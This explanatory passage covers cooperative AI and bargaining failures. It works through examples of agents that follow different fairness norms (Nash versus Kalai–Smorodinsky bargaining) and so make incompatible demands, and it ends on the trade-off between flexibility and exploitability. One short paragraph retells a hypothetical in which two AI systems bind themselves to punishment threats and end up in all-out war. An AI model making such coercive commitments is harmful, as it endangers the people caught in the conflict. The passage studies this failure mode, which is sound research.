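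The leaders might try to settle the matter by agreeing on what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can fail. In its game, two players can agree on an outcome worth 4 and 1 or one worth 2 and 2, and they get nothing if they disagree. The first outcome has the larger total, 5 against 4, while the second is better for whoever is worse off. A coin toss between them gives an average of 3 and 1.5, which has the largest product, the standard the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. Each choice follows from a respectable principle, and two players who follow different principles may end up with nothing.

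In Kokotajlo's most alarming example, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish bullies severely, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

The two solutions can divide the same territory quite differently. Suppose two states are dividing ten provinces and get nothing without a deal. A values each province at 1. B values five of them at 2 each and doesn't care about the rest. Nash's solution gives each state five provinces, which maximises the product of their values, at 5 × 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each state two-thirds of its maximum value of 10, so A gets 6⅔ provinces and B gets 3⅓. If each leader has bound itself to fight for the solution that favours its own state,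 their demands add up to 11⅔ provinces. Each demand is fair by that leader's own standard, and complete transparency would only confirm that both leaders are sincere.

Stastny and colleagues found the same kind of failure in experiments with learning algorithms. Methods that usually lead to cooperation broke down when several reasonable agreements existed and the agents followed different norms. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated significantly more often. A leader might likewise bind itself to accept any of several fair divisions instead of only its favourite. But in the provinces example, if B's leader will accept either five provinces or 3⅓, a rival who has read its mind can insist on giving it only 3⅓. Stastny and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off in which the flexibility that makes cooperation more robust also makes an agent easier to exploit.
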